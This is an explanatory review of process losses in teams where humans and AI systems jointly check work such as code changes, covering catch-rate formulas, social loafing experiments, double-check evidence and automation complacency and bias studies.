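# Process losses in human-AI oversight teams and their effect on error catching

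## What an oversight team is and how its losses are measured

In many software projects, a person and an AI system both review a proposed code change before it goes into the product. Each is a checker, meaning a person or AI system that examines work to find errors. An oversight team is two or more checkers, at least one human and at least one AI, who share responsibility for catching errors in the same work. The team's catch rate is the share of real errors that it detects. Psychologists who study small groups have long known that a group usually achieves less than its members' separate abilities would allow, and they call the gap a process loss. For oversight teams, the open questions are how big the gap is, what causes it, and whether it can cancel the benefit of adding the AI.

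Code review gives an idea of how common such teams are. On GitHub, a large code-sharing site, developers submit each change as a "pull request" for others to inspect and approve. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written. About 61% got no review. Of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, AI systems alone reviewed 58.8%, humans alone 10.1%, and both together 31.1%. So a human and an AI both reviewed roughly one in eight of all the AI-written changes. This probably overstates real oversight, because 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix or rerun something, and did not assess the code.

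Catch rates are hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a full list of the errors. Experimenters get around this by planting errors or by reviewing old work whose errors have since been found. Vaughan (2026), in *The 80% Threshold*, cites a retrospective analysis in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that its automated review would have caught about 33% of past bugs that reached production. Those bugs had already passed whatever checks the company had at the time, so the 33% is roughly an estimate of what the AI would have added to those checks, not its catch rate on errors in general.

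### Steiner's equation

The psychologist Ivan Steiner set out the basic distinction in the 1960s. Researchers, Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained, had often confused what groups accomplish with what they have the ability to accomplish. By 1972 Steiner had an equation for it, which Hackman (1998), in *Why Teams Don't Work*, remembers seeing on the board as a beginning doctoral student:

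actual productivity = potential productivity − process losses

Steiner divided the losses into motivation losses, where members try less hard than they would alone, and coordination losses, where they fail to fit their efforts together. In a code review, a motivation loss occurs when a human skims a change because an AI is also checking it. Psychologists call it social loafing when people try less hard because a task is shared. A coordination loss occurs when an AI reports a real bug in a comment thread that nobody opens.

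Measuring a team's process loss requires an estimate of its potential performance. *Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) describes the usual method, which is to measure how the members, or people like them, perform alone and then combine their results into the product of a hypothetical group, called a nominal group. In brainstorming experiments, for example, each person writes down ideas in a separate room, and the experimenter merges the lists and removes duplicates. The same method suits error checking. The human and the AI check the same work separately, and the experimenter merges their lists of errors. The team's potential catch rate is the share of all real errors in the work that appear on the merged list.

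How individual performance combines into team performance depends on the task. When people pull a rope together, their individual pulls add up. Climbers who are roped together move at the pace of the slowest. In error checking, one member catching an error is enough, at least if the rest of the team accepts the catch, so the team's performance on each error depends on the member best able to catch it. That member can differ from one error to the next, so two equally skilled checkers can together catch more errors than either would alone.

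Researchers disagree about whether the equation should also have a term for gains. Hackman and a colleague published a version with one in 1975, and Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck still use it. By 1998, Hackman had concluded that there was "no empirical justification for that extra term" because nominal groups usually beat groups whose members interact. That evidence comes from groups of people. In a mixed team, an AI's remark about one line might lead the human to a bug neither would have found alone. Any measured gap is therefore best read as a net figure, losses minus any gains.

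### The catch rate of two independent checkers

*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) gives a formula for the potential. It reanalyses an experiment in which groups of four had solved puzzles more often than individuals had, a result the original experimenter had credited to discussion within the groups. Lorge and Solomon calculated how often a group would succeed if discussion contributed nothing and the group solved the puzzle whenever at least one member could. If one person succeeds with probability P, a group of k people succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^k. On one river-crossing puzzle, 3 of 21 individuals had found the answer, which predicts success for 46% of groups. In fact 3 of 5 groups succeeded, a difference that chance could easily produce. The formula did clearly worse on another of the three puzzles, which three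 groups but no individuals had solved. Five groups are too few to settle much, but the formula shows that a group can outperform an individual without its members helping each other at all.

For two checkers with catch rates p1 and p2, an error escapes only if both miss it, so

team catch rate = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Suppose a human and an AI each catch 80% of errors. Each misses 20%, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both, and the team should catch 96%. If the human is less careful when working with the AI and catches only 60%, then 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% get past both, and the team catches 92%. This drop of four percentage points doubles the number of uncaught errors, which are the ones that do damage.

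At 92%, the team is still well ahead of the 80% that the human would catch alone, in spite of its process loss. How much slackening would it take to wipe out the benefit? If h is the human's catch rate alone and a is the AI's, the team falls back to h when the human's catch rate inside the team drops to

1 − (1 − h)/(1 − a)

With h and a both at 80%, this comes to zero: the human could stop reading altogether, and the team would still catch as much as the human used to. A weaker AI leaves much less room. If it catches 60%, the human can slip from 80% to 50% before the benefit is gone. If it catches 30%, a slip from 80% to about 71% is enough, and any further slackening leaves the team worse than the human was alone. (The formula assumes that the human never catches more than h and that the two miss errors independently.)

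### When the checkers miss the same errors

Independence is a generous assumption. Some errors are hard for everyone, like a bug that shows up only when three files interact. The standard way to allow for this is a correlation r between one checker's misses and the other's, and Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use it for a human paired with an AI. With miss rates q1 and q2,

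probability that both miss = q1q2 + r√(q1(1 − q1)q2(1 − q2))

The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, which is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. If a miss is scored as 1 and a catch as 0, the covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus q1q2, and the standard deviation of each score is √(q(1 − q)).

If the same two checkers each miss 20% of errors and r is 0.5, then 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of errors get past both. The team catches 88%, eight points less than under independence, with no loss of effort. An independent AI would catch 80% of the errors that the human misses, but this one catches 40%. At r = 1, the AI misses exactly what the human misses and adds nothing. At r = −0.25, the lowest value possible with these miss rates, each checker catches everything the other misses, and the team catches 100%.

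Slackening and correlation add up, as these team catch rates show:

| | Independent misses (r = 0) | Correlated misses (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human 80%, AI 80% | 96% | 88% |
| Human slackens to 60%, AI 80% | 92% | 82% |

Correlated misses count as a process loss only if working together causes them. If the human and the AI would miss the same errors when working separately, their merged list would lack those errors too, and the team's true potential is 88%, not the 96% given by the independence formula. But if the human misses an error because the AI's report drew attention elsewhere, the resulting correlation is a process loss in Steiner's sense. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing the team with a nominal group but not by comparing it with the independence formula, so the nominal group is the better comparison.

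There is some evidence that the overlap between human and model errors matters in practice. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how these errors must correlate for the combination to outperform both the human and the model. It finds that current models do not naturally meet these conditions on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, and that prompts designed to make the errors less alike had limited effect. Forecasting differs from error checking, though, because a forecaster must settle on one answer, while a team of checkers can keep all the errors that either the human or the model finds.

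### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"The team did better" can mean that it beat one human alone, that it beat its best member, or that it came close to its potential. Suppose the human alone catches 80% of errors, the AI alone catches 90%, and their misses are independent, so the team's potential is 98%. If the team catches 86%, it beats the human by six points but falls four points short of the AI and twelve short of its potential. A report that gives only one of these comparisons can make the same team look good or bad.

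Researchers on human-AI collaboration call it augmentation when the pair beats the human alone, and synergy when it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Research on human groups uses similar terms. In *Too close or too far hurts*, Meslec and Curseu call it strong synergy when a group beats its best member, and weak synergy when it beats only its average member.

In the largest body of evidence on people working with machines, whether combining them shows a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, where g is the difference in averages in standard deviations) but worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.35). Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024),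 found the same pattern with mostly older, non-generative systems, with g = 0.64 against humans alone and a negative result against the better of the two.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes behind these averages come with a measurement of the AI alone, and results varied greatly between experiments. The tasks also include creative work and many kinds of decisions, so the averages don't directly estimate performance in error checking. Neither average measures process loss. In a checking task, a team that catches less than its best member must be below its potential, because the merged list contains everything the best member found, but the best member's score doesn't show how far below. A team can also beat its best member and still miss a good part of what its members could find.

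Papers that use the term "process loss" do not always measure it against Steiner's baseline, the team's potential. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) applies Steiner's idea to teams in which language models play the human members, and describes process loss as a failure to turn members' resources into productivity. Its baseline is a single AI agent working alone. This is a reasonable comparison, but it measures the team against one member, and Steiner's baseline is higher.

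In a fictitious example from Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, individuals pull 100 kg on average and groups of four pull 105 kg. The groups outperform the average individual but fall far short of the 400 kg that four people could pull if each matched that average.

### False alarms

Catch rate alone is not enough to judge a checker, because one that flags every change has a catch rate of 100% and is useless. False alarms, which are flags on work that has nothing wrong with it, also have to be counted. Adding a checker tends to raise both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. If the human and the AI each independently flag 10% of sound changes, and the team treats a flag from either as an alarm, it raises an alarm on 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of sound changes.

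A team's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate and its rule for flags that only one member raises. If 50 of 1,000 changes contain an error, one checker with an 80% catch rate finds 40 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Two such checkers find 48 errors and raise about 180 false alarms if the team acts on a flag from either one. The second checker therefore adds eight catches and about 85 false alarms, each of which someone has to investigate. If the team acts only when both checkers raise a flag, false alarms drop to about 10, but the team catches only 32 errors, fewer than one checker would catch alone.

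Companies that sell AI review are aware of the trade-off between missing errors and raising false alarms. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, its AI reviewer, Copilot, makes no comment in 29% of reviews because "silence is better than noise". InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. That is a low rate of false alarms if the engineers reliably marked the incorrect findings, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the AI missed.

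Developers on open-source projects have been less receptive to AI reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, against 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The difference can't be read as a false alarm rate, because developers may have turned down a suggestion because it was wrong, because it was correct but trivial, or because they never gave it proper attention. If they ignored a suggestion that pointed to a real error, the team lost an error that the AI had caught.

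### Four ways to add an AI

Studies of oversight teams differ in where they put the AI, and each arrangement has its own natural baseline.

| Arrangement | How it works | Natural baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, human second | The human sees the AI's findings before or while checking | The human alone |
| Separate checks | Neither sees the other's findings until both have finished | The human alone |
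| Replacement | The AI takes the place of one of two humans | The two humans |
| Addition | The AI joins an existing pair of humans | The two humans |

Anthropic uses the first arrangement. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that AI agents review nearly every pull request at the company but leave approval to people. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced AI review, although more comments don't necessarily mean more errors caught. Separate checks come closest to a nominal group, since neither checker can rely on the other's findings while working. Each may still try less hard because it knows the other exists.

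Many projects on GitHub require a set number of approvals before a change can be merged. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that lets the AI's approval count as one of them. In a project that requires two approvals, the AI can therefore replace one of the human reviewers. Comparing the resulting team with one human alone would overstate the AI's benefit, because the project used to have two human reviewers.

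Replacing a human checker with an AI can still raise the team's catch rate, even if the AI is the weaker checker. For example, two humans who each catch 80% of errors, and whose misses correlate at 0.5, together catch 88%. If an AI that catches only 60% replaces one of them, the pair catches 92% when the AI's misses are independent of the remaining human's, but 82% when they correlate at 0.5. If the AI is added and both humans stay, the three catch about 95%, provided the AI's misses are independent of the humans'.

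## Less effort when two people share a check

All these calculations treat the checkers' catch rates as fixed, but a person's catch rate may depend on whether someone else is checking the same work. Psychologists have run many experiments on how sharing a task affects effort, nearly all with people working alongside other people. Some include a machine, but only as the thing people check, so the results apply to human-AI teams only by analogy.

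### From rope pulling to social loafing

The research began with Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured how hard people pulled on a rope alone and in groups in the second half of the 19th century. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one person pulled 63 kg on average, three people pulled 160 kg, and eight pulled 248 kg. The pull per person was 93% of the solo figure in pairs, 85% in groups of three, and only 49% in groups of eight.

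Steiner attributed this mainly to poor coordination, since people who pull together may pull at slightly different moments or in different directions. The losses seemed to fit this explanation because they grew roughly in proportion to the number of links between members. A pair has one link, a trio three, and a group of eight 28. If one person's full pull counts as 1, the groups fell short of their potential by 0.14, 0.45 and 4.08, or roughly 0.15 per link. But the same pattern would appear if each person pulled about 7% less for every companion, for whatever reason, so the pattern is not evidence for poor coordination over low effort.

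Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination. They first repeated the original rope-pulling experiment with 17 groups of six students. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo strength, trios at 82% and groups of six at 78%. The researchers then tested 36 students who only believed that they were in a group. Each student wore a blindfold and held the front of the rope, while confederates behind them swayed the rope and grunted but did not pull. The students had no one to coordinate with, but they still dropped to 90% of their solo strength with one imaginary partner and to 85% with two. More partners made no further difference. Lower effort therefore accounted for most of the loss.

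Latane and colleagues saw a flaw in this experiment. Confederates who were not pretending to pull stood and watched, so students had the biggest audience when they pulled alone. Perhaps the audience made them try harder, and sharing the task had no effect. Their own experiment kept the audience constant. Six students at a time wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of shouting, and each had to shout as loudly as possible. Students produced 82% of their solo output when they wrongly believed that one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they wrongly believed that five others were.

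When people shouted in pairs, they produced only 66% of the sound expected from their solo shouting. Of the 34 points lost, 18 came from lower effort, which Latané and colleagues named social loafing, and 16 came from coordination problems, such as sound waves cancelling each other out.

One suggested explanation concerns incentives. If n people share the credit equally and nobody can tell who did what, each person gets only 1/n of the reward for their own effort, or half in a pair. The students' effort fell by much less than half, so this incentive can't have been their only reason to shout.

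### When people loaf

In *Social Loafing*, Karau and Williams (1993) pooled 78 studies and found that people put less effort into shared tasks than into individual ones, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. This means that about two-thirds of people working alone try harder than the average person in a group.

Karau and Williams explained the results with their collective effort model. In this model, people work hard on a shared task if they expect that trying harder will improve their own performance, that their performance will change the group's result, and that the result will bring them something they value. Effort drops when any of these expectations is weak. People therefore loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when it duplicates someone else's, when they expect a co-worker to do well, or when they don't care much about the task.

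Error checking meets several of these conditions. When a reviewer approves a code change, the approval looks the same whether they read every line or glanced at the title. An error needs to be caught only once, so a second checker's work often duplicates the first's. The better the other checker is, the less likely one's own reading is to make a difference.

Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, distinguishes two motives for holding back. Free riders slack because somebody else will do the job. Other people slack because they suspect their partner is free riding and don't want to be exploited, which psychologists call the sucker effect. Norbert Kerr found both in a 1983 experiment. People pumped air less vigorously than they did alone when their partner was capable and hard-working, and also when their partner was capable but slacking. They kept up their effort when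 they worked for their own score beside someone equally lazy, so they were not just copying the slacker. The sucker effect would be especially harmful in a pair of reviewers, because one person would read less carefully just when the other had stopped reading properly.

### Two people watching the same machine

The closest tests of shared checking come from researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin, who built a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Participants do three jobs at once. They use mental arithmetic to order chemicals, open and close valves to exchange coolant, and monitor an automated system that diagnoses the state of reaction chambers and proposes what to do. To check a diagnosis, participants have to open two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. If they don't start within five seconds, the chamber disappears and they can no longer check it.

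Domeinski and colleagues used a simulation of this kind in 2007, and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel used one with 46 participants in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013). In both studies, people who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often than people who worked alone, and they were more likely to miss a failure. Neither study compared a pair's combined performance with one person's. That comparison would have been difficult because the people working alone already scored close to the maximum.

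*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) compared people who monitored automation alone with people who shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation. The study had 36 participants, and those in pairs were told that only the team's result would count. Partitions and a ban on talking kept partners from knowing what each other had checked. Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, while people with a partner fully checked 85. In the pairs, an average of 125 diagnoses were checked by at least one partner.

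The difference between the 125 diagnoses that pairs checked and the 112 that people checked alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Their figures support a weaker claim, that loafing cancelled about half of that benefit. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses independently would together cover about 137, a gain of 25 over one person. The pairs gained 13, which an experiment with 36 people could easily fail to detect.

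More worryingly, participants who shared the task checked slightly less as the 48-minute session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. The pairs' clear lead in the first two of the 12 blocks almost disappeared in nearly all the later ones. The experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught, because the automated system never failed during the session.

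*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments on a similar task. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only their team's result to matter found 25% fewer automation failures than participants working alone. Even with both partners' catches combined, these pairs did no better than one person. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures. Their teams did better than one person.

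### How much loafing cancels a second checker

Even after a drop as large as 25%, many pairs would still catch more errors than one person working alone. Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of errors. If two such people both drop by 25%, each catches 60%, and if their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. This is better than 80%, but well below the 96% they would have caught without the drop.

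The break-even point for two equal checkers follows from the formula for independent misses. If a lone checker has catch rate h, and each member of the pair has catch rate p, the pair is no better than the lone checker when

1 − (1 − p)² = h, so p = 1 − √(1 − h)

For h = 80%, p is about 55%, so both people must catch 31% fewer errors than they would alone. Better checkers reach the break-even point sooner, because there is less for a second one to add:

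| Lone checker catches | Pair catches without loafing | Each member's break-even catch rate | Drop that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 29% | 41% |
| 80% | 96% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 24% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 78% | 18% |

If a person working alone catches 89% of errors, and sharing the check makes each person catch 25% fewer, then adding a second checker brings no benefit. So one possible explanation for Cymek's 2018 result is that people working alone were already very good at the task, as they had been in the earlier Berlin studies.

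Another possible explanation is that partners missed the same failures. Both had to do arithmetic and open valves while they monitored the system, so a failure that was hard for one to check may have been hard for the other too. If two people each catch 60% of failures, a correlation of only 0.17 between their misses is enough to lower the pair's catch rate from 84% to 80%.

The pairs may also have had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect. A gain of four points is hard to distinguish from chance without many participants or many failures, and "did not surpass" in a psychology abstract usually means the difference was not statistically significant. Loafing clearly removed much of the second person's value in these experiments, but perhaps not all of it.

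The loss can be worse in larger teams. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied guards at nuclear facilities. If each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three are more reliable than one person, but bigger teams eventually become less reliable. For example, suppose a lone checker catches 80% of errors, and each new colleague lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points. If their misses are independent, two or three people catch about 88%, four catch 82%, and five catch only 67%. This assumption is harsh, because in the rope-pulling and shouting experiments, effort fell most with the first companion and much less or not at all with later ones.

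### Checking one after the other

The Berlin pairs worked in parallel. In many workplaces, including most code review, the second checker starts after the first has finished and can see what the first found. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a study of circuit-board inspection with a robot, describes an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less over time. They also missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

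If 1,000 products contain 50 defects and the first person catches 96% of them, only two are left. The second person could inspect hundreds of products in a row without finding anything new and would learn that checking rarely helps, even though those two defects are the only reason to have a second check.

An obvious remedy is blinding, or hiding the first checker's results until the second has finished. A blinded second checker doesn't see the first one's nearly perfect record and has all 50 defects to find instead of the two that the first one missed. Blinding also makes the second checker's catch rate measurable. If the first checker found 48 defects and the second independently found 36 of those, the second's catch rate is about 75%, at least for the kind of defects the first one finds. This estimate isn't possible without blinding, because the second checker already knows where the 48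 are.

Blinding probably can't prevent loafing by itself. The partners in the 2016 Berlin experiment loafed even though they couldn't see each other's checks. They knew that someone else was watching the same system and that only the team's result would count, and that was enough. Blinding also makes the second checker spend time finding defects that the first has already found.

A checker's place in the sequence can also affect how accountable they feel. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a system with backups. The arrangement could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on the backup's status. People who were more accountable worked more accurately and spent longer on the task. So a second check doesn't have to make people careless if they still expect to answer for their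 own part.

### Feedback as a remedy

Promising people individual feedback is the best-tested remedy for loafing on shared checks. It restored the advantage of pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, and it reduced loafing in the 2013 experiment by Manzey and colleagues. In both cases participants expected the feedback only after they had finished, so it couldn't have taught them to check better. They must have tried harder because they expected someone to look at their results.

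Individual feedback also seems to help tired people. In *Social loafing under fatigue*, 64 male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. Their performance got worse over time, especially when they worked as a group. In a second experiment, where all the students worked in groups, performance declined less when the experimenters publicly announced each member's results than when they announced only the group's. This matters for checkers who work long shifts, although few work under conditions as extreme as 20 hours without sleep.

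Feedback on the group alone is sometimes enough to prevent loafing. In 1989, Harkins and Szymanski published two experiments in which people normally loafed because nobody could evaluate their individual output. One used a vigilance task, where participants watch for signals that are easy to miss, much as they would when checking for errors. When participants were given a standard for judging the group's performance, the loafing disappeared, even though individual contributions remained hidden. A software team could try something similar by planting 20 bugs a month and telling reviewers how many a typical team finds. It is unclear why a group standard worked here, since the Berlin participants loafed even though they knew that the team's performance would count. Perhaps it matters that people can tell what a good team result looks like.

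All of this feedback depends on knowing which errors were there to find. Experimenters know because they created the errors. In ordinary work, a manager can easily count how many changes someone reviews, but rewarding that number could encourage people to approve changes faster and read them less.

### Double checks outside the laboratory

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative evidence that double checks work in high-consequence industries other than healthcare, such as aviation and chemical manufacturing, which have relied on them for decades. They found nine studies, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Two of the studies were in aviation, three were on chemical manufacturing tasks, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and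 visual search.

The failure of all nine studies to find double checks superior is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the studies were of only fair quality. A study too small to detect a moderate gain will report no superiority whether or not the gain exists, so nine such studies can all give the same result for that reason alone. The review may also include some of the Berlin experiments, since they simulate a chemical plant, in which case it is partly the same evidence. Still, if double checks usually came close to their potential, the gain would be large, and at least a few of the nine studies should have detected it.

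### When people work harder in groups

Other research has found the opposite of loafing. In the oldest example, social facilitation, people do better at simple or well-practised tasks when others are present. Shepperd traces it to an experiment Norman Triplett published in 1898, in which children turned a fishing reel faster against a competitor than alone. But the presence of others tends to impair performance on new or difficult tasks. Having others present might speed up a routine inspection, but it seems less likely to help someone find a subtle bug in unfamiliar code.

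A second effect is social compensation, where people work harder because they expect their partner to do badly. Williams and Karau demonstrated it in 1991 by asking students to think of uses for a knife. Students who expected a partner to contribute little produced more ideas when the ideas counted toward a shared total than when they were scored individually, as long as they thought the task mattered. Whether people compensate in this way or show the reverse, the sucker effect, may depend on how much they care about the result. A reviewer who will have to fix any missed bug has good reason to care.

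The Köhler effect is named after Otto Köhler, who in the 1920s had members of a Berlin rowing club lift weights until they were exhausted. When two of them held one heavy bar together, the weaker partner often kept going longer than when lifting alone. The pair had to stop as soon as either gave up, so the weaker partner's effort was indispensable. Both partners could also easily see who was weaker.

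Real teams also show such gains. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances and found evidence that swimmers try harder in relays than in individual races. In a later review, Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues (2021) argue that social psychologists came to see loafing as nearly inevitable partly because they relied heavily on laboratory experiments. That criticism applies to the Berlin studies. The 36 participants in 2016 were nearly all students, had no experience of the task, received €15 or course credit, and had far less to lose from a missed failure than a real plant operator does.

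The largest synthesis, *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?* (Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier, 2021), supports both sides to some extent. It pooled 622 effect sizes and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort, but it did find gains in some kinds of teams and losses in others. The effect depended on whether a person's contribution was dispensable, whether members could compare themselves with each other, and whether anyone could evaluate their individual work. It made no clear difference whether teams had formed just for the study or whether the task was meaningful, so two of the usual objections to laboratory evidence did not hold up. The finding about meaningful tasks also casts some doubt on the idea that people stop loafing once they care about a task.

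By these criteria, an ordinary double check is badly designed. Unlike a relay swimmer's leg, which is timed separately and which the team needs in order to finish, a second checker's effort is usually invisible, and the team can finish without it because a missed error may not come to light for months. This makes the Berlin results more credible as a guide to double checks, even though the participants were students and the stakes were small. But the loss isn't inevitable when two people share a check, since a team can make individual results visible.

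Making each checker's contribution indispensable is harder. A team could have each person check different items, but then no item would get a second check. It could also act only on errors that both people flag, but it would then catch fewer errors than one checker working alone.

Asking checkers whether they are slacking is unlikely to reveal the problem. Torka and colleagues found that people who tried harder in teams said so, but people who tried less did not. In the 2016 Berlin experiment, participants who shared the monitoring felt less solely responsible for it than those who worked alone. They did a quarter fewer checks but rated their motivation about the same.

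## Missed errors when a machine checks first

When an AI reviews a code change before a human does, its comments can affect where the human looks and what the human believes. Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms call it automation complacency when people check a usually reliable machine too little to notice when it fails, and automation bias when people use a machine's output in place of their own search and judgment. Either can produce an omission error, where a reviewer misses a bug because the AI did not flag it. Automation bias can also produce a commission error, where a reviewer follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, for example by accepting the AI's fix while a test is still failing.

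The evidence on both comes from people working with machines, so it is closer to oversight teams than the experiments on pairs of people are. But many of the machines were simple monitoring aids from the 1990s.

### How attention drifts

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, one of the researchers behind the Berlin experiments, argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that both problems come from how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so they look less often at whatever a machine already covers and spend the time on tasks that nobody else is doing. This is sensible up to a point, but while the machine works, the person sees no sign that they are looking too little, so they look even less. When the machine fails, they either haven't looked at the evidence or have looked without taking it in. The result is an omission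 error if the machine failed to raise an alarm, or a commission error if it gave a wrong instruction. Only failures that the person notices lower their trust and bring their attention back.

On this account, complacency should depend on having other things to do, and it should be worse with a machine whose performance never varies. The account draws on an experiment that found both. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

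After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than participants using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so even a poor machine can apparently cause complacency if it is predictable. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

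An engineer who reviews code between other jobs, with an AI that performs much the same every day, meets both conditions for complacency. Giving reviewers fewer competing tasks seems a more practical way to keep them alert than making the AI worse for part of the day, which would also leave them more errors to find.

### Gains and losses from the same aid

Parasuraman and colleagues compared machines with each other. To find out whether a machine makes people miss things they would otherwise catch, researchers also need a group that works without one. Skitka describes such a comparison in *Automation*, the final report of a research programme for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to a joystick task, in which they kept a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed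 a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. If a student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a false prompt on six.

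Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six false prompts, or 65%. Only one of them resisted every false prompt, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, they scored higher overall:

| Type of event | Number | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
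|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Aid gave a false prompt | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

(The score of about 6 follows by subtraction. Students without the aid received no false prompts, so they had nothing to be misled by.)

The aid led to 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. Accounts of the study tend to report only one of these effects. In the abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) state that students without the aid did better on the monitoring task. That is true of the six unannounced events, but not of the total score in the NASA report.

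At one point, the NASA report gives students with the aid "a 65% accuracy rate" on the unannounced events, but they missed an average of 2.44 of six, which is 59% accuracy. The 65% is most likely the error rate on false prompts, copied into the wrong place. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which describes the published study, gives 41% and 3% for missed events and 65% for errors on false prompts, and all three match the averages.

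The same figures give a rough estimate of process loss. Excluding the false prompts, the aid announced 88 of the 94 events, or 94%. Students caught 83% without the aid and 92% with it, so the pair did better than the human alone but slightly worse than the aid alone. Combining the aid's announcements with what students noticed unaided would have caught all 88 announced events and nearly all of the other six, since students without the aid noticed an average of 5.82 of those. Potential performance was therefore close to 100%, compared with the 92% achieved, a process loss of nearly eight points.

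Omission errors account for less than a third of that loss. The pairs fell about 7.2 events short of their potential, and the aid had failed to announce only 2.3 of those events. It had announced the other five or so correctly, but the student then pressed the wrong button or none. The scoring exaggerates this difference somewhat, because any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, while the 88 ordinary events required the correct button.

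A less reliable aid would have done more harm. The aid raised students' success by about 13 percentage points on events it handled properly and lowered it by about 38 points on events it failed to announce. If students treated a worse aid the same way, and it gave no false prompts, the net benefit would disappear once it failed to announce about a quarter of events. But students who noticed that the aid was poor might go back to watching the gauges.

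### Failing to look or refusing to believe

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of the events that it should have announced, but their average estimate was 81%. So people can overestimate how often a machine fails and still rely on it too much from moment to moment.

Differences between students fit the attention account. Students who reported more failures by the aid made fewer errors. Their estimates of how often it gave a wrong instruction correlated at −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. Perhaps noticing a failure made students more watchful, or watchful students noticed more failures. Skitka reads the correlations differently, and the NASA report concludes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, a picture it calls contradictory. But students were asked how often the aid had failed, so a negative correlation means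 that those who thought it less reliable made fewer errors.

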